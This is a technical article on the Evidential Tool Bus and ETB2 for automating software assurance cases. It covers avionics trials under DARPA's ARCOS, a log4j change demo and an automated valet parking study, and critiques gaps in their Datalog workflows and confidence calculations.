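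Confidentiality is a further obstacle. To check a Cyberlogic proof, a reviewer needs the policies of everyone who contributed to it, and Ruess and Shankar doubt that organisations will publish theirs. They propose a form of encryption that would let a reviewer learn whether the proof is valid without seeing the policies.

fortiss has also tried a shared ledger. In fortiss' *Distributed Evidence Network*, a coordinator registers the tools that each organisation offers on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain system for known members. A user requests a static analysis, for example, a node that has the analyser runs it, and the node then reports the result to the network. Ruess and Shankar argue against blockchains on the ground that users must trust complicated programs running on many computers, whereas Cyberlogic requires them to trust only a cryptographic proof checker. Their criticism is aimed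 mainly at networks of anonymous participants, so it applies less strongly to this one. A ledger does make it difficult to alter a result after the event, but the result is still whatever the node reported.

### An alternative built on continuous integration

Rueß (the Ruess of the Cyberlogic report) had earlier worked with Tewodros Beyene on a framework that kept the idea of the bus but replaced most of its mechanisms. In *Evidential and Continuous Integration of Software Verification Tools*, Beyene and Rueß (2018) were concerned with cost. They cite estimates that producing the evidence required by DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, costs $50 to $100 per line of executable code.

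Their framework expresses the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses diagrams to break a safety goal into smaller goals and link these to evidence. Engineers can save a good argument as a pattern and reuse it. The framework runs the tools through a continuous-integration server, a program that rebuilds and retests software whenever somebody changes it. *A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024), a paper on risk management for medical devices, identifies the server as Jenkins.

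Building on Jenkins was a sensible response to the limits that Rushby had listed, because such servers routinely schedule jobs and spread them over several machines, and many companies already have one. GSN is also more familiar to safety engineers than Datalog. However, a GSN diagram does not execute as a Datalog workflow does, so a GSN pattern needs separate software to connect its goals to jobs. A company also has no particular reason to believe results from another company's ordinary integration server, which is the problem that Cyberlogic addresses.

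Both authors later worked on ETB2, which uses Datalog. The team behind the automated driving study still drew its argument as a diagram, in a notation like GSN, and then translated it into Datalog by hand. It plans to automate the translation.

### The state of the code

The original ETB is dormant, though sources disagree about when it was last changed. Its only packaged release is version 1.0.1, from 7 October 2015. In *EvidentialToolBus*, Cruanes, Hamon and colleagues label this release as alpha software for Python 2.6 and 2.7. Gorczyca and colleagues say the implementation is no longer maintained and was last changed in 2016, but GitHub's record for the PyPI package dates the last upload to the repository to 28 October 2022. SRI has not marked the repository as archived.

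Both dates could be right, because GitHub counts an upload to any branch of a repository, even one that leaves the main code unchanged. The later date is therefore weak evidence of maintenance. The use of Python 2 is a bigger practical problem, because Python's developers ended support for that version in 2020. Rushby proposed the architecture in 2005, and it was supposed to last at least fifteen years.

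ETB2 is in better condition. Shankar points to a copy at SRI, the automated driving study cites one at fortiss, and fortiss offers the software and its documentation for download. The most recent published application appears in *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024), presented at an avionics conference that September. In its *Partner call Evidential Tool Bus*, fortiss reports successful use in healthcare, defence and aviation projects but still calls the software a "prototype". The call, which has since closed, sought a small or medium-sized company to help develop ETB2 for 12 to 18 months from spring 2025.

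## What trials in avionics and automated driving show

SRI, fortiss and their partners have tried the bus mainly on certification, where somebody outside the project has to accept the result. In civil aviation, that person usually judges software against DO-178C. The standard sorts software into levels by the harm that a failure could do. Each level has its own objectives, such as documenting the requirements, tracing them to the code and measuring how thoroughly the tests cover it. Rushby, in *Logic and Epistemology*, sets the number of objectives beside the failure rate that each level is meant to achieve:

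| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | $10^{-9}$ |
| B | hazardous | 69 | $10^{-7}$ |
| C | major | 62 | $10^{-5}$ |
| D | minor | 26 | $10^{-3}$ |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, plus more checking by independent people, yet its failure rate is a hundred times lower. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't clear how extra work on correctness leads to a particular failure rate.

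Shankar and colleagues describe a more direct approach, the Overarching Properties, which has three objectives. Intent means the developers have correctly captured what the system should do. Correctness means the design meets that intent. Innocuity means anything in the system beyond the intent has no unacceptable effect on safety. If a drone's autopilot contained leftover code for a camera, the developers would have to show that this code could not disturb the flight.

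Verification tools help a lot with correctness and much less with intent. In Rushby's terms, they reduce logic doubt but leave epistemic doubt about the premises. Rushby (2013) gives an extreme example in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*: a proof of God's existence checked with PVS. The proof is formally correct, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to question the premises.

Rushby thought a framework such as the ETB could largely eliminate logic doubt. For instance, a reviewer could remove an assumption and see how the proof fails. Expert opinion would enter the proof through a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. People could then concentrate on epistemic doubt, which has caused more trouble in aviation. According to Rushby, every software-related incident in commercial aircraft began with faulty system-level requirements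 or with software requirements that didn't match them.

Rushby suggested replacing detailed models with simple constraints to reduce epistemic doubt. A simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but a safety argument may need only the maximum stopping distance. Engineers can check that distance on a test track more easily than they can check every equation in the simulation. He expected it to be much harder to show that a list of hazards is complete.

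### A fail-safe module for a drone

The avionics trials were part of ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software), a DARPA programme. In *ARCOS*, DARPA says certification is slow because it relies on human evaluators, who can't keep up with the evidence, and because there is no sound way to evaluate a component once and reuse the result. GE Research (2022) said recertifying a modest code change could take a year and cost $5 million. GE was leading a $10.5 million ARCOS project at the time, so it had a reason to pick a striking figure.

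ARCOS splits the task into generating evidence, curating it (organising it and recording where it came from), and building and assessing the assurance case. The DesCert project, run by SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington, worked on generating evidence. For its 2022 report, the team chose ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for small rotorcraft, and wrote a separate fail-safe module for it. If the module detects a low battery, loss of GPS, loss of contact with the ground or departure from the permitted airspace, it commands the drone to return to its launch site, hover or land.

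The team made its most useful discovery while writing the requirements in CLEAR, Honeywell's structured requirements language. The original plan was for the drone to return to launch if its battery was low and to land immediately if it was critically low. Battery problems took priority over loss of GPS. But the drone needs GPS to find its way back, so with a low battery and no GPS, even a program that correctly implemented the plan would have dangerously attempted a flight the drone couldn't navigate. The team added a rule to land immediately in this case.

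Automatic checks of the finished requirements found no contradictions but reported gaps. For example, the battery requirements gave no command for a drone with GPS and a battery level of 51. This was a false alarm, because that is normal flight and another set of requirements covers it. The team planned to develop a way to check each set separately without such false alarms.

The team also used SRI's Sally model checker to verify one property for each of four sets of requirements. The team describes the battery property as requiring the module to leave its normal state whenever the charge drops below a set limit. But the printed query fixes the battery level at 19, so a proof covers only a battery that reads 19 at every step, not one that reads 18 or 5. Even if Sally's reasoning is correct, a reviewer who read only the description would wrongly believe that the proof covered every level below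 the limit.

Timing is a clearer example of a property that proof alone cannot establish. SRI had proved with PVS that messages between two parts of such a system arrive in order if the shortest gap between sending one and the next is longer than the maximum delivery time. The fail-safe function runs every 100 milliseconds, so its messages arrive in order if each is delivered within that time. Delivery time depends on the hardware and the network, so Radler, the SRI tool that builds the software from a description of its architecture, adds monitors that check it while the system runs.

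Shankar and colleagues report some measurements, mostly of code outside the drone. One of their analysers examined five C programs of 5,000 to 50,000 lines and proved that about 60% of the non-trivial pointer accesses could never use a null pointer, a common cause of crashes. It could not prove the other 40% safe, but they were not necessarily faulty. Another tool, the Checker Framework, found a contradiction in a Java library that the team used to monitor the drone. One file declared that a method never returned null, and another defined it to return null.

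### Evidence from Baseline DesCert

In 2022 the project was still tracking its evidence with Baseline DesCert instead of ETB2. Baseline DesCert extended the build program Gradle and was designed to rerun tools when programmers changed the code and to save the results. Only two analysis tools had working plug-ins: Randoop, which generates tests, and Daikon, which observes a program as it runs and suggests properties that may always hold. A third plug-in sent the results to RACK, the evidence database that GE and Galois developed for ARCOS.

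The report prints the evidence from a small example project. Randoop generated 885 tests, none of which revealed an error. However, Randoop was set not to output tests that reveal errors, so this result doesn't show that there were no errors to find. Baseline DesCert saved the settings in the same file as the result, so a careful reviewer could spot the problem, which would not have been possible from the claim "Randoop found no errors" alone.

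The project was still far from a full DO-178C submission. It covered several objectives for levels C and D, and only one of its tools, Honeywell's test generator HiLiTE, had been through tool qualification, which shows that a tool is reliable enough for certification work. The team considered qualifying the others far too expensive for a research project. The team also lacked the cost data to test the project's central idea, that efficient arguments are cheaper in the long run.

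### The 2024 avionics workflow

By 2024 the team had moved to ETB2, and that year Shankar and colleagues demonstrated it on an industrial workflow covering all three parts of ARCOS. *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (Varadarajan, 2024) presents a demonstration workflow as a single Datalog rule with nine conditions. The first four bring in the system models and run the Checker Framework, Radler and Text2Test, Honeywell's requirements analyser. The next two perform a security analysis and load the results into RACK. The last three update the assurance case, check for violated properties and add any violations to the case as "defeaters", recorded reasons to doubt a claim.

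The assurance case itself is in the editor ASCE. In 2012 Rushby hoped that ASCE would use the bus as its back end, but instead ETB2 calls ASCE as one of its services.

In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues tested this arrangement by changing the source code to depend on a version of log4j, a Java logging library, with a known security vulnerability. ETB2 detected the change and determined that it affected the Checker Framework and, through its results, the security analysis. It reran both. The Checker Framework's new results violated a security property, and another service generated an argument fragment against the claim that relied on that property. ETB2 attached the fragment to the case, where the claim turned red.

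The choice of what to rerun follows from the rule. The Checker Framework takes the code files as input, whereas Radler and Text2Test take architecture and requirements files, which had not changed. Rerunning only the affected tools is an advantage over rerunning everything, but Varadarajan and colleagues don't say how much time it saved. One staged change also can't show how often ETB2 would miss a dependency in a large project.

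ETB2 can also derive the workflow's top claim when the security property no longer holds, because adding a defeater is one of the workflow's conditions. The claim means only that the process has run, and a reviewer has to open the ASCE case to learn whether the property holds.

The real log4j crisis of December 2021 would have been a harder test. Thousands of organisations learned that code they had used for years was vulnerable. Their files had not changed, so a system that watches only for changed files would not have responded. ETB2 could handle such a case if the workflow took a list of known vulnerabilities as an input, because updating the list would then trigger the security analysis.

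### Other ways to automate a case

ETB2's main strength among these systems is that it runs tools and tracks dependencies. Other systems focus on the argument. CLARISSA, the ARCOS project behind the new ASCE features, builds cases from reusable templates called theories. Each theory lists the evidence it needs and the defeaters an engineer must answer. ASCE then translates the case into a logic program, and a solver searches it for contradictions and unanswered defeaters. ETB2 checks that each step of a proof matches a rule, but it doesn't look for reasons the rule might be wrong.

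People have begun to use language models for the parts they write in English. Varadarajan and colleagues use them to extract the objects and properties in a claim so that ASCE can turn the claim into logic. Honeywell also uses them to draft formal requirements from informal descriptions. Varadarajan warns that the output is not always reliable and needs human review, after which the established tools can check it for conflicts and gaps. A well-formed requirement can still describe the wrong behaviour, as the drone's battery plan did, so the reviewer has to know how the system should behave.

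The avionics tools have continued to find users. fortiss' *Case study Certibus* combines ETB2 with CLEAR and Text2Test for continuous security verification, an approach fortiss calls scalable. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces a website that keeps the programme's tools and data available.

### A car that parks itself

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, a paper from fortiss and the car-parts maker DENSO, applies ETB2 to an automated valet parking system. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the system drives it to a free space. The main safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless the car is standing still.

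A planner computes a path and a controller keeps the car on it. If an object detector reports an obstacle within a safety distance, the controller applies the emergency brake. The detector is a learning-enabled component, so its behaviour comes from training data. The controller can't brake for a pedestrian the detector misses, so the whole safety argument depends on the detector.

The team numbered its safety goals and wrote them as Datalog rules. Here they are with shorter names and without most of the output reports:

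```
g1(Car, Reqs, Domain, Data, Fails) :-
    parts(Car, Detector, Planner, Control),
    g2(Reqs, Specs),
    g3(Detector, Planner, Control, Specs, Domain, Data),
    g4(Car, Specs, Domain, Fails).
g2(Reqs, Specs) :-
    g6(Reqs), g7(Reqs, Specs).
g3(Detector, Planner, Control, Specs, Domain, Data) :-
    g8(Detector, Specs, Domain, Data),
    g9(Planner, Specs), g10(Control, Specs).
g4(Car, Specs, Domain, Fails) :-
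    g11(Car, Specs, Domain, Fails),
    g12(Car, Specs), g13(Car, Specs).
```

Reqs stands for the requirements in ordinary language and Specs for their formal versions. Domain is the set of conditions in which the car may operate, Data is the detector's datasets, and Fails is the list of failing tests. The top goal, G1, is that the car is safe. It holds if the requirements are in order (G2), the components are safe (G3) and the complete system is safe (G4).

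ETB2 uses these rules to decide what to repeat after a change. When the requirements change, it sorts the goals as follows:

| Goals | Subject | What ETB2 does |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2 | the whole case; the requirements | reruns them |
| G6, G7 | validating and formalising the requirements | reruns them |
| G3, G8, G9, G10 | the components | reruns them only if the results above change |
| G4 | the complete system | reruns it only if the results above change |

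Suppose an engineer replaces "pedestrian" with "person on foot". The text has changed, so ETB2 repeats the validation and formalisation. If the resulting formal specifications are the same, ETB2 can keep the evidence about the components. If the engineer instead requires the car to stay a metre away from pedestrians, the specifications change too, and ETB2 has to repeat the work that relied on the old ones.

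The published list leaves out G11, G12 and G13, which cover scenario-based testing, security monitoring and run-time monitoring. All three use the specifications, so they should be in the same group as the component goals. The omission may be a mistake in the paper, since rerunning G4 would normally lead to them. If ETB2 did skip them, the assurance case would combine new specifications with tests of the old ones.

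Retraining the detector, one of the study's main reasons for automatic updates, could cause a similar problem. New training data affects G1, G3 and G8, because their rules mention Data. The system tests in G11 depend on Car instead, and the wrapper for the testing tool receives Car as a file path. If engineers saved the retrained detector at the old path, the value of Car would stay the same, and a procedure that compared only these values would not repeat the tests. The study doesn't work through this case. Giving each trained version its own path would avoid the problem.

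### Failing tests under a safety claim

OpenSBT, the tool used for goal G11, searches simulated scenarios for ones in which the car fails. In the published run it found some, and ETB2 stored them as evidence for G11. The wrapper records its claim once OpenSBT has run, without checking the results, so G11 holds however many failures OpenSBT finds. Since G4 and G1 require only that G11 holds, ETB2 could use tests that the car failed to derive the claim that the car is safe.

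The published rule for G4 does not take account of the test results. The simplest repair would be to add the condition nil(Fails), so that the goal holds only if the list of failures is empty. That may be too strict, because OpenSBT searches for failures and could find them in scenarios that would never occur in a real car park. A project could instead require an engineer to review each failure and attest that it is acceptable.

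The team also acknowledges that users have to write and validate the workflows by hand, which it found manageable for simple cases but expects to be harder for a full case with many more goals. It shows in detail how to connect only one tool, OpenSBT, and plans to add the others that a complete case would need. It reports no timings, so the study can't show whether ETB2 saves work overall. The team also plans to generate Datalog from argument diagrams, which would prevent copying errors, but if a diagram specified only "scenario-based testing", the generated rule would probably have the same gap.

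### How much confidence a claim deserves

The study also didn't measure how much confidence its claims deserve, such as the claim that OpenSBT had found all the failing scenarios. The team says a tool's predicate could include a confidence score as an extra argument, and plans to extend ETB2 in this direction.

CLARISSA already has ways to calculate such scores. One of them, which Varadarajan and colleagues call the Good measure, asks how well evidence E distinguishes a claim C from its opposite:

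$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

Suppose a safe car would pass a set of tests 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so a pass gives a certifier very little evidence that the car is safe. If an unsafe car would pass only 1% of the time, the ratio is 99, and a pass is strong evidence.

CLARISSA combines claims by adding up their doubts. If the doubt about G2 is 1%, about G3 5% and about G4 4%, the doubt about G1 is 10%. This is cautious, because the chance that at least one of several claims is false can never be more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. But with a hundred claims at 1% doubt each, the sum reaches 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can be higher.

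CLARISSA follows the method in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which treats probability as only one of four perspectives on confidence; logical soundness is another. ETB2 could store the scores and do the calculations, but somebody would still have to estimate how often an unsafe car would pass.

### Evidence about a learned detector

The study's diagram divides the detector's safety into four goals, which cover its data, model, verification and behaviour in use. The printed Datalog stops one level higher, at G8, so a single tool or person would have to confirm that the whole detector is safe, even though it is the least predictable part of the car.

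Engineers can separate what they can prove from what they have to measure. For example, they might use a model checker to show that a car stops in time if its detector reports every pedestrian within ten metres. They would then run trials to measure how often the detector meets that condition.

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would still get through 3,000 independent trials without a miss about 5% of the time, since $(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$. So 3,000 clean trials are fairly good evidence that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000, provided the trials resemble the places where people will use the car. A retrained detector would need new trials. The same method could not support a failure rate anywhere near the one for level A aviation software, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure.

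OpenSBT's results can't be used in this calculation, because it searches for scenarios in which the car is likely to fail. A car that fails 10% of them might fail very rarely on the road. The search is better suited to finding weaknesses that engineers can fix, or conditions they should exclude from the car's permitted domain. If they exclude heavy rain, for example, the car has to recognise heavy rain and not drive in it, and the assurance case needs evidence that it does this.
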